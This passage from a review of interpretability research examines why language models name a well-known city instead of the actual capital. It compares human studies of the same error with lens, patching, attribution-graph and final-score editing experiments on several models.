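Hu and colleagues recruited Americans whose first language is English. One group of 56 people typed answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Illinois?" while a program logged every keystroke. Another 41 people saw the capital and its competitor side by side and pressed a key to choose. Everyone answered all 42 competitor questions.

GPT-4o sorted the typed answers into five groups: the capital, the competitor, another city in the same place, "not sure", and anything else. This let the researchers accept small spelling mistakes. Participants had promised not to look anything up. The researchers discarded about 5% of the typed answers because they had fewer keystrokes than letters, which sometimes meant the person had pasted the answer.

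People and the Llama-2 models did slightly better when they were given the names of both cities than when they had to produce the capital's name themselves. We would expect this if part of the difficulty is recalling the capital at all, and not only choosing it over the better-known city.

The main question was whether a model's middle layers say anything about people that its final scores don't. Hu and colleagues first predicted human behaviour from four numbers at the last layer: how spread out the probabilities are, the capital's rank, its log probability, and the margin. Then they added one measure taken from across the layers and checked whether the prediction improved. For Llama-2 7B, these measures were among the most useful:

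| Human behaviour | Measure from the model's layers | F statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Typing exactly the right capital | Capital's reciprocal rank (1 divided by its rank), summed over layers | 43.5 |
| Number of backspaces while typing a correct answer | Layer with the largest boost | 21.5 |
| Choosing the right city of two | Layer where the margin rises most | 25.3 |
| Response time when choosing correctly | Layer with the largest boost | 13.0 |

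A larger F statistic is stronger evidence that a measure adds explanatory power, but it doesn't show how much of the variation in people's behaviour the measure explains.

The results make psychological sense, because typing an answer requires people to come up with Springfield, while choosing between two cities only requires them to prefer it to Chicago. The capital's own standing in the model best predicted whether people typed it correctly, and measures comparing the two cities best predicted their choices. Hu and colleagues predicted this difference in advance, which makes it more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. The larger Llama-2 models gave broadly similar results.

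Still, the study has much less data on this point than it seems to. The 56 participants each answered 42 questions, giving 2,352 answers, but there is only one model value per question, so only 42 in total. The regressions in the earlier version allow for some people being better or slower than others, but not for some questions being unusual for reasons unrelated to the model. If Americans know Sacramento unusually well, the regressions count that one fact dozens of times. The baseline also has 15 terms (four predictors and all their interactions), which is a lot for 42 questions.

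People backspace when they are unsure of the answer, but also when a name is hard to spell, as Tallahassee is. Long, unusual names also tend to take several tokens, and Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token answer becomes top-ranked later in the model. A long, unusual name could therefore cause both a late rise and a lot of backspacing, without any competition from Miami.

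People answered only the 42 competitor questions, not the 20 questions without a famous rival city. Their data can show which of the 42 people find harder, but not whether a famous rival slows people down.

Other research does support a link between layers and speed. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like*, compared models with people reading sentences. Earlier layers matched a fast measure, how long readers' eyes rest on a word, while later layers better matched slower signals, such as a brain response called the N400. But reading words is a rather different task from recalling a capital. Hu and colleagues say they have shown that they can predict human behaviour but have not yet explained it.

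### People make the same mistake

Two well-known ideas from psychology fit this error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's availability heuristic is the habit of judging something by how easily examples come to mind. In Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic, a person who has heard of only one of two options picks that one. Someone who has never heard of Harrisburg might call Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania by recognition, while someone who knows both names but thinks of Philadelphia first is closer to using availability.

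Availability is probably a better analogy for a language model than recognition. The name Harrisburg appears many times in most models' training data, so there is no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar names. It is still only an analogy, because every answer passes through the same number of layers. An answer can lead in the early layers, but it isn't quick in the human sense.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, studied this error in people. They wrote 50 statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", one for each US state, where X is the state's most populous city. About two-thirds of the statements are false. Three groups judged them true or false: 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students, and 33 other people from MIT.

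Most people in the last group said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Only about a third got it right, according to RetailWire, which quotes an interview with McCoy. The group is well educated, but the question makes the mistake easy by suggesting the wrong city.

A majority vote gives the wrong answer here, and weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because the people who were right were about as confident as the people who were wrong. Prelec and colleagues also ask everyone what share of other people will say yes, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. On the Philadelphia question, people expected only about 23% to say no, but about a third did, so the method chooses "no" even though most people voted "yes".

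This works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who think Philadelphia is the capital have no reason to expect disagreement, so the predicted share of "yes" votes is too high.

Prelec and colleagues use a simplified model of two questions to prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer. In this model, everyone starts with the same prior belief and knows how many people would vote yes if the statement were true and how many if it were false. Each person then receives one piece of private evidence and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

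| | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the capital? | No | Yes |
| Shared prior probability that it is | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if it is the capital | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if it isn't | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |

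The votes and the confidence levels are identical, yet the correct answers are opposite. Only the predictions differ. A yes voter on Philadelphia, for example, puts the chance of being right at

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3,

and so predicts a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 86%. No voters predict 71%, and the average over all voters is 81%. The actual 67% falls short of that, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, 67% is well above the predicted 42%, so the rule picks "yes".

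Real people don't fit this pattern exactly, but the rule worked well on the state capitals, making 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. On a set of 80 general knowledge questions, the improvement was only 14%. State capitals suit the rule unusually well because a famous wrong city helps the informed minority predict what everyone else will say.

Repeated sampling from a language model has the same weakness as a majority vote. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 79%, the most common of a hundred sampled answers will almost certainly be Sydney. With people, it helps to compare an answer's popularity with how popular it would be anyway. Hu and colleagues did something faintly similar in the earlier version of their study. They also gave the models the bare prompt "The capital", which names no country or state, to see how the two cities score without that information. They plotted these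 scores for comparison but left them out of the analysis.

### Was the famous city really ahead?

For several reasons, the middle-layer results may not show that Chicago's fame gives it an early lead that later layers correct, though that is the natural way to read them.

The margin can be negative because Chicago is strong or because Springfield is weak. Questions with a competitor tend to have less famous capitals than questions without one. Marseille is a weaker rival to Paris than Chicago is to Springfield, but Paris is also far better known than Springfield. If obscure capitals take more layers to retrieve, they will have a later time to decision whatever the rival is.

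A simple check would be to replace Chicago with a less famous Illinois city, such as Peoria. If Springfield still trails in the middle layers, Chicago's fame isn't needed to explain the result. If Springfield trails only Chicago, the usual explanation based on fame becomes much more plausible. States such as Vermont, which have a small capital and no big city, would also be better controls than France.

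Another problem is that the layer measures compare only the first token of each name. For New York State and Louisiana, the biggest city starts with "New", a very common word, so a high score for it in the lens could mean New York, New Orleans or just "new". The later version measures accuracy on the whole name instead, adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. A model could therefore count as right about a capital while the capital's first token still scored lower than the biggest city's.

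The number of tokens also affects when an answer appears. Gupta and colleagues tracked correct answers to factual questions in several models. On average, one-token answers became top-ranked at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3 8B. For longer answers, the first token did so at about layer 25 in both models. If the capital takes three tokens and the famous city takes one, the capital may well appear later for that reason alone. The timing difference between short and long answers disappeared when the models were wrong, so it may not apply when a model names the wrong city.

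The lens is another source of doubt, though less so in the middle layers than in the first few, because its readings get closer to the model's real output in later layers. Hu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the tuned lens, for the models that had one, and got largely similar results. But they were checking how well the layer measures predict human behaviour, so those results don't directly confirm that the bigger city leads in the middle layers.

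### What early guesses look like

Gupta and colleagues found that early layers favour frequent tokens. They gave four models passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer.

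Their explanation is that at the first layer, a model has gathered little information from the rest of the sentence, so its best guess is whatever is most common. Later layers improve on that guess.

They also checked whether the tuned lens itself caused the effect, since its training gives common tokens more influence. They trained a new lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. The word was still one of the most frequent early guesses, so the lens's training probably isn't the cause.

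However, the ten most common tokens are mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of", and "Chicago" is rare by comparison. An early preference for "the" over "Springfield" is therefore weak support for the claim that models start out preferring Chicago. The same principle might apply among cities, with the model defaulting to the most common city name until it has identified the capital, but these results don't test that.

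Another of their experiments is closer to the problem. When Pythia-6.9B labeled sentences as positive or negative, the valid labels reached the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model. After that, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. On multiple-choice exam questions, the middle layers showed some preference for option A. In both cases, the model first narrows the candidates to answers of the right type, and one of them then leads by default. This is quite like Chicago ranking ahead of Springfield, except that the prompt's worked examples had already supplied the possible answers.

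Gupta and colleagues also tested this account without relying on a lens. They took the internal vector at the answer position from a run on a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of a run on an exam question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. By that later layer, the vector determined which set of answers the model would choose from. Copying vectors between a question about Illinois and a question about another state could show at which layer the vector determines that the answer will be a city in a particular state, and whether this happens before it determines that the answer will be the capital.

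## Tracing which components favour the prominent city

A lens may show Chicago ahead of Springfield halfway through a model, but not which components put it there. The attention part of each layer has several heads, each of which reads from chosen earlier positions in the text. Researchers can estimate how much each head or MLP added to each city's logit. They can also switch a component off, or replace its output with a vector from another run (activation patching), and see whether the answer changes.

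Most of this research examines how models get facts right. It can suggest how a model might come to name Sydney instead of Canberra, but only a few studies trace wrong answers directly.

### How a model finds the right answer

Several later studies build on an account of recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model in question completes correctly. Applied to "The capital of Australia is", their account has three steps:

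1. **Subject enrichment:** the early and middle layers add information about Australia to the vector at the word "Australia".
2. **Passage of the relation:** information about "capital of" moves to the final position, where the model predicts the answer.
3. **Attribute extraction:** later attention layers use that information to pull Canberra out of the enriched vector for Australia.

One study tested for enrichment by applying the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and counting how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share came close to 50% in the later layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's original embeddings in GPT-2. The MLPs do most of the enriching, since switching off ten early MLP layers in a row at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention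 layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Enrichment isn't very selective. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. A vector for Australia could easily contain both Canberra and Sydney.

A test called attention knockout suggests the order of the steps. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to certain earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. Some information may still get through, for example if it moved between positions before the blocked layers.

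For the last step, they converted each attention layer's output at the final position into scores for every token. They counted an extraction event when the top-scoring token was also the model's final answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of the questions had an extraction event in at least one attention layer and 31.3% had one in an MLP layer. Just before these events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers weren't simply copying a token that already ranked first.

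Extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the question. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject reduced the share of questions with an attention extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%. Blocking attention to everything except the subject reduced it to 31.5%. In a patching test, later attention layers received an early version of the subject's vector, taken before enrichment was complete. This reduced extraction by up to 50%, which is good evidence that extraction relies on the earlier enrichment.

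The definition of an extraction event would also apply to errors, since a layer could rank Sydney first in a run where the model answers Sydney. Geva and colleagues didn't examine such runs. Some of the correct answers they studied may also be poor examples of recall, because the GPT-2 facts appear to be the same set in which Saynova and colleagues later found many probable shortcuts.

### Adding up partial support

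In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation selects the right fact about the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a cruder process in which several components each add some support to the right answer, and often to many wrong ones. The model then outputs the answer with the highest total.

They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and a small set of handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: Germany has capital city". They measured what each head adds to each token's logit, then split that amount according to which words the head was reading. They found four kinds of component:

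| Component | What it reads | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Mainly "Germany" | Facts about Germany, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | Mainly "has capital city" | Many cities, whatever the country |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds of answer, with extra support for Berlin |
| MLP layers | The vector at the final position | Many answers of the right type, with no preference for Berlin |

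A head counts as a subject head if, on average, it gives the correct answer more than ten times as much support through the subject's words as through the relation's words. For a relation head, the ratio is reversed.

Subject heads often support facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds a good deal to the score for "basketball". Relation heads, by contrast, support much the same cities for every country. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the main relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which suggests that these heads make little use of the subject.

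They compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. The number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is yes if the total is above 1.5. Neither test is enough alone, but the sum always gives the right answer.

A sum of this kind could produce the Sydney error if Australia supports Sydney much more strongly than Canberra. Chughtai and colleagues don't report such a case. The following example applies their account to the error, using invented numbers:

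| City | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Canberra | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wellington | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Sydney wins, and Canberra's margin is −1.5. Now multiply everything in the relation column by k. The margin becomes

(3 + 2k) − (6 + 0.5k) = 1.5k − 3.

The two cities tie at 7 when k is 2. When k is 3, Canberra scores 9 and Sydney scores 7.5, so the model answers correctly. Canberra stays 3 points ahead of Wellington throughout, because the relation supports both capitals equally.

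Weakening the subject's contribution would also help Canberra, as long as some of it remains. At half strength, Sydney and Canberra tie at 3.5, and below that Canberra leads. With no contribution from the subject, Canberra ties with Wellington because nothing in the sum identifies the country. Some steering experiments scale individual heads in roughly this way.

Real models don't separate the two sources this cleanly. A mixed head adds support from both, so scaling it changes both columns. Chughtai and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Word order may matter too, because the subject comes first in their prompts and a model processes "Germany" before it reaches "capital". In "The capital of Australia is", the relation comes first, so the vector for Australia could already favour capitals.

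### An update that turns a country into its capital

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which predates transformers, gives each word a single fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a result close to the vector for Rome. Adding the same difference between Paris and France to the vector for Florida leads to Tallahassee rather than the better-known Miami.

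Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in GPT-2 Medium. They gave the model one solved example, the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. At layer 18, the logit lens ranked "Poland" first. After the MLP in layer 19 added its output, "Warsaw" ranked first.

They saved that MLP's output and substituted it for the MLP outputs in the last six layers while the model processed nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". This text has nothing to do with capitals, and the model would normally repeat "China" next. With the saved output substituted, its top prediction became Beijing.

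The vector worked only some of the time. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital typically rose from about 10th place to 3rd, and it reached first place in 21.3% of cases. For US states, it rose from about 17th to 4th. In about 37% of the world capital cases, the vector had no real effect and the country's name usually still ranked first. Occasionally an unrelated city ranked first, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was smaller in GPT-J.

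The saved vector is the same for every country, so by itself it can't favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. Most of the information linking each country to its cities must already be in the residual stream, unless later attention layers add it. This is quite close to Chughtai and colleagues' sum, with the country supporting its own cities and the update supporting capitals in general. For Australia, the update would have to favour capitals strongly enough to overcome any lead Sydney already had.

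It is also unclear whether the vector means "capital" or "main city", because Warsaw is both. The US results help, since many state capitals are fairly small cities and these also rose in rank. But Merullo and colleagues report only the rank of the right answer, so for Illinois, Chicago may have risen as much as Springfield.

### Do attention heads fetch the best-known fact?

The invented example assumes that the subject gives Sydney twice as much support as Canberra. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that attention heads do tend to move the best-known facts about a subject.

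They train a second model to write texts that would produce nearly the same output from a given head, then look for what these texts have in common. If the texts mention Prague, Bohemia and other Czech things, but the questions in them vary widely, the head's output probably contains "something Czech" and little about the question.

The analysis covered 25 important attention heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, using facts the model knows. Six of the heads nearly always carried information about the relation, and five nearly always carried information about the subject. The others varied from prompt to prompt.

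Attention heads that carried information about the subject usually moved what Huang and colleagues call its "main" attribute, whether or not the question was about that attribute. In one case, a head carried "soccer" for a question about sport and produced almost the same output for a text about the language someone speaks. In another case, the head carried information about audio when the question was about who owned something. Different heads sometimes moved different facts about the same subject. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another his language or nationality.

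This gives a different reading of Geva and colleagues' extraction events. They tested the output of a whole attention layer, which adds up many heads. Suppose the question is who created LGA 775, a processor socket. Some heads support things connected with the socket, including Intel, while others support companies in general, including Apple, Nintendo and Intel. Intel has the highest total even if no head supported it alone. An extraction event therefore doesn't show that the relation selected the answer.

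If the relation, here "capital of", selects the attribute, Sydney should get support only when that selection fails. If heads move the main attribute whatever the relation, Sydney may get support every time someone asks for Australia's capital, and the model has to support Canberra more strongly to answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues are cautious about their result. They studied 25 heads in one model, and other heads may well select facts according to the relation. Deciding what counts as a subject's main attribute also takes some judgement. When the subject is a country, the heads may carry only a general association with that country. One head's output amounted to "related to the Philippines", and the matching texts mentioned the city of Cebu, a local television programme and a common surname. A signal meaning "related to Australia" would support both Sydney and Canberra, without necessarily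 favouring Sydney.

In one example, GPT-2 XL places "U of York" in Canada. After "U of York is located in", its top two predictions for the next word are "the" and "Toronto". With the full name, "University of York", its leading predictions include "Yorkshire" and "England". For the short form, one attention head carries Canada-related information, presumably because the model has confused the English university with York University in Toronto. The head may be working normally on a subject that earlier layers have misidentified.

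### Errors where the right answer was available

Yu and colleagues gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to Llama-2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, then sorted the errors by whether the model had retrieved the right answer. To check this, they applied the logit lens to each layer's MLP output at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted it as retrieved and called the error an extraction error. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment error.

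| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this measure, Llama-2 retrieved the right answer in more than three-quarters of its errors. But the measure is lenient, because the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens. Canberra could rank 300th, far behind Sydney, and still count as retrieved.

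The answer also gets a new chance at every layer. If the rankings in Llama-2's 32 layers were random and independent, any given token would reach the top 1% at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%.

The layers aren't independent, so the real rate for an irrelevant token is probably lower. But common answers such as "London" might rank fairly high for many subjects. Some of the extraction errors could easily be cases where the model never usefully retrieved the fact.

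The results for GPT-J are another reason for doubt. GPT-J answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia, whose errors were mostly of the other kind. This weakens Yu and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. The split between the two kinds of error may depend partly on how well the logit lens decodes each model's MLP outputs.

Few of the questions resemble the Australian one. In the paper's breakdown by relation, only 703 of 9,543 questions ask for a capital, while others ask about native languages, manufacturers and continents. The sample capital question asks about Porto District, whose capital is Porto, so there is no more famous city to name by mistake.

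The answer key also has mistakes. One of the three printed examples of an extraction error is Llama-2's answer that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia. The key lists Germany, but he was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. A more relevant example is Darrell Nulisch, whom the model placed in Chicago instead of Dallas.

#### Testing which components cause the error

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching to check whether these components cause the errors. It takes three runs:

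1. Run the model normally and record how far the wrong answer leads the right one.
2. Add random noise to the subject's embedding, keeping only noise that reduces this lead.
3. Keep the noise, but put back one MLP or attention output from the normal run, and measure the lead again.

If putting back one component's output restores much of the prominent city's lead, that output probably helped cause the error. The paper also describes copying the other way, from the noisy run into the normal one, but the idea is similar. For enrichment errors, the largest effects came from MLPs in the lower layers, at the subject. For extraction errors, they came from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer.

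This supports a distinction between the two groups, but even with the noise, the wrong answer remained more likely on average. Its lead in log probability fell from 11.7 to 2.3, which still makes it about ten times as likely as the right answer. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the noisy runs as ones in which the model prefers the right answer.

The noise may also have worked just by hiding the subject. In the invented example, removing Australia's contribution leaves Canberra ahead of Sydney by 2 to 0.5, though the model is no better at recalling facts about Australia. The patching result would still be useful, because it would mean that the subject's support for the wrong answer is carried by the upper attention layers, where we would expect to find it given Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads.

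#### Stronger ties to the wrong answer

In extraction errors, as the comparison of embeddings showed, the subject is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. The same is true of enrichment errors:

| Average over three models | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
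| Noise that fails to make the model prefer the right answer | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

So a stronger tie to the wrong answer doesn't distinguish the two groups. In extraction errors, the subject has stronger ties to both answers, as we would expect for Australia, Sydney and Canberra. These errors are also much easier to reverse with noise. That fits a close contest between two known answers, but also an error that depends on the subject's identity, which the noise obscures.

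Yu and colleagues conclude that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors. Their figures slightly support the opposite conclusion, because extraction errors have higher entropy, which means more uncertainty.

#### Training the components to do better

Their repair method is a form of fine-tuning. It adds two targets to the usual one of predicting the right answer, both applied to layers 20 to 25:

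- The MLP outputs should give the right answer a high probability.
- The attention outputs should favour the right answer over the wrong one that the model gave before.

In effect, the attention target tries to raise the margin inside those layers. Yu and colleagues trained each model on questions it had got wrong, then tested it on versions of the same questions that GPT-4 had reworded. They also checked how many of its originally correct answers survived. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches:

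| Model | Training method | Reworded questions correct | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama-2 | Their method | 47.6% | 95.5% |
| Pythia | Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9% | 89.9% |
| Pythia | Their method | 46.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-J | Their method | 43.8% | 89.4% |

The method was also better than ordinary fine-tuning at correcting errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama-2 scored 48.2% on the test's reworded questions with the method, compared with 44.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

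These are decent improvements, but the models had trained on the answers to the test questions. As with Kang and Choi's fine-tuning, it isn't clear that the gains would carry over to other facts. And because the method trains MLPs and attention together, we can't tell from its success which of them caused the errors.

### Attribution graphs of capital questions

In 2026, two groups traced how language models answer questions that are explicitly about capitals. They used attribution graphs, which show the components that contributed to an answer and how those components affected one another. Researchers typically score a component by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the output changes with that activity.

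A popular test question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier studies found that models first work out the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of this kind for Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. They had another language model sort the components of each attribution graph into labelled groups. In 97 cases, one of the groups represented the unnamed state or country. Doubling that group's activity made the right answer more likely, and switching it off made the right answer less likely, even for questions the model had originally got wrong.

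That seems to conflict with the invented sum, where doubling Australia's contribution would help Sydney more than Canberra. But Patel and colleagues measured the right answer's probability, not its margin over the best-known city, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that "the" is also a possible next word, with a fixed score of 10:

| | Sydney | Canberra | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
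| Score before | 6.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Probability before | 2.9% | 0.6% | 96.4% |
| Score with the subject doubled | 12.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability with the subject doubled | 91.5% | 1.0% | 7.5% |

Canberra has become more likely, but the model now answers Sydney. Strengthening the country's representation can therefore make the right answer more probable without correcting the error.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare particular cities. The researchers sorted the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 64 clusters, based on which words in the question drive each neuron and which answers it makes more or less likely. A language model then wrote a label for each cluster. For three of the questions, the researchers switched off one cluster at a time and recorded the five most likely next tokens.

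The California question is the most useful, because "Los", the start of Los Angeles, competes with Sacramento. The margins here follow from the published probabilities:

| Cluster switched off | Sacramento | "Los" | Sacramento's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Nevada | 93.4% | 3.2% | 3.4 |
| state name bias | 74.2% | 14.6% | 1.6 |
| not[major city capitals] | 97.7% | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| capital city first token | at most 0.5% | 3.0% | −1.8 or lower |

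The Nevada cluster has very little effect, so it serves as a comparison. Removing the cluster labelled "not[major city capitals]" raises Sacramento's margin by about 1, so on balance that cluster favours Los Angeles. The "state name bias" cluster favours Sacramento, despite its label.

The cluster labelled "capital city first token" responds to the word "capital" and makes the names of many capitals more likely. It behaves like the relation's contribution in Chughtai and colleagues' account. When it is removed, "Los" overtakes Sacramento, as the sum of contributions in that account would predict, although the model's top answer becomes "California". In the Texas question, removing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" causes the other kind of mistake, in which the model keeps the relation but partly loses the state. Austin falls from 96.5% to 52.7%, while Oklahoma rises to 22.1% and Atlanta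 to 11.8%.

However, these questions all mention a city, which may give that city an advantage unrelated to fame. When Arora and colleagues switched off the capital cluster for the Georgia question, Savannah stayed in the top five and Atlanta dropped out. Atlanta is the capital and by far the bigger city, but Savannah is apparently the one in the question. In the Texas question, Dallas likewise stayed and Austin dropped out. Los Angeles may have overtaken Sacramento for the same reason. A plain question such as "What is the capital of California?" would be a better test.

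The graphs also can't show whether the relation selects facts or only adds support. Arora and colleagues treat which words each head reads as fixed when they build the graphs, so the graphs leave out any effect the word "capital" has on what a head reads from "California".

One cluster does promote a famous wrong city. It responds to Louisiana and the Gulf coast, and in the question about New Orleans it raises "New" more than any other token, although the capital of Louisiana is Baton Rouge. The researchers switched clusters off for only three states, and Louisiana wasn't one of them, so it is unclear whether this cluster ever stops the model from answering correctly.

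## Editing a model's final scores to find out why the right answer loses

Switching off part of a network, as Arora and colleagues did, also changes what the later layers compute. Ruscio and Thompson let the model run normally to the end and edit only the last vector, which the model compares with every token in its vocabulary. They can then ask how much Canberra's score would have to rise, or Sydney's fall, for the model to answer correctly.

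Ruscio and Thompson gave eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. The models got the first token of the answer wrong on roughly 71–85% of the questions. Ruscio and Thompson then repeated the experiments on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

All the figures here come from the corrected version of October 2026. Numbers from an earlier version are unreliable because Ruscio and Thompson applied the model's final rescaling step twice when they recomputed its scores. For the Qwen3 models, the resulting scores matched the model's actual top token at most 34% of the time, and for Qwen3-8B almost never. The corrected scores match it 98–100% of the time, and the only disagreements are exact ties.

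### Readable but not selected

Ruscio and Thompson call an answer readable if a reader can pick out its first token from the middle layers ahead of decoys taken from other questions. They call it selected if that token ranks first in the model's final scores, ignoring words like "the" that don't begin an answer.

They looked for the right answer in the model's internal vectors with the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise the right token. A probe can succeed by luck, so they trained a second one on shuffled labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The real probe found the right answer in 27–31% of failures and the shuffled one in 10–15%. The difference suggests that in around one failure in six, the vectors contained information about the right answer that the probe could use.

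The three readers also differ in which failures they mark as readable. Each marks between 95 and 164 failures per model, but only 40 to 60 are marked by all three. This test is stricter than Yu and colleagues' top-1% rule for extraction errors, so it unsurprisingly finds fewer cases.

### Two ways to split the margin

Write h for the final vector after rescaling, and w for the vector that the model stores for a token. The token's logit is w · h, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For the Australian question, the margin is therefore

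margin = (w_Canberra · h) − (w_Sydney · h).

The first term is the answer's support and the second is the alternative's. The margin can be negative because Canberra's support is low, Sydney's is high, or both.

The same margin also splits another way. Let h̄ be the average of the final vectors over many prompts. Then

margin = (w_Canberra − w_Sydney) · h̄ + (w_Canberra − w_Sydney) · (h − h̄).

The margin between two tokens' final scores has two parts. The first is a baseline, the lead that one token has over the other in an average context. The second is whatever the question adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Canberra trails Sydney by 1.0 in an average context, and that the question about Australia's capital takes off another 0.5. Canberra's margin is then −1.5. For the model to answer correctly, the question would have to add more than 1.0 instead.

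### Raising the right answer or lowering the wrong one

For their main edits, Ruscio and Thompson first measured how much support the answer and its strongest alternative have when a model succeeds. They then took the failures and moved one or both to those levels. These are the shares of failures in which the correct first token came out on top, across the eight models:

| Level copied from successes | Answer's support changed | Alternative's support changed | Both changed |
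|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 32–82% | 4–10% | 44–92% |
| Median | 83–92% | 3–8% | 86–97% |
| 75th percentile | 94–98% | 0.5–4% | 94–100% |

Moving the final vector by the same distance in a random direction fixed fewer than 1% of failures, so the direction of the edit matters.

The two edits are not equally demanding, so the results may count less against the Sydney explanation than they first appear to. On a first reading, it seems that the right answer loses because it has too little support and that the rival's strength hardly matters.

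When a model fails, raising the correct answer's score to its typical level in successes will usually make it win, because that level was high enough to win in those cases. Setting the competing city's score to its typical level in successes helps much less. When a model answers correctly, Sydney may still be a strong second, with 13.5 against 15 for Canberra. If Canberra scores only 12.5 in a failure, setting Sydney to 13.5 still leaves Sydney ahead.

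Other wrong answers may also outscore the right one. If Canberra scores 8, Sydney 14 and Melbourne 13, cutting Sydney to 11 makes the model answer Melbourne. The poor results of the alternative edit therefore suggest that the right answer is rarely a close second, but they don't show that the rival was weak.

The original alternative edit had a flaw, since it could raise a rival's score if that score was already below the typical level. For the Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson used a version that could only lower the score. That version fixed just 1–6% of failures, so the flaw doesn't explain the difference between the edits.

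The bigger problem is that we must already know the right answer to make the edit, and the edit works whether or not the model has stored that answer. When failures where the logit lens could *not* read the answer were matched to readable ones with similar margins, raising the answer's support worked in 83–97% of the unreadable cases, more often than in the readable ones. The same edit could presumably make a model output an arbitrary name such as "Copperton". Its success shows how far the right token was from winning, but provides very little evidence about whether the model had stored the fact or why the token's support was low.

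### When raising Canberra also raises Sydney

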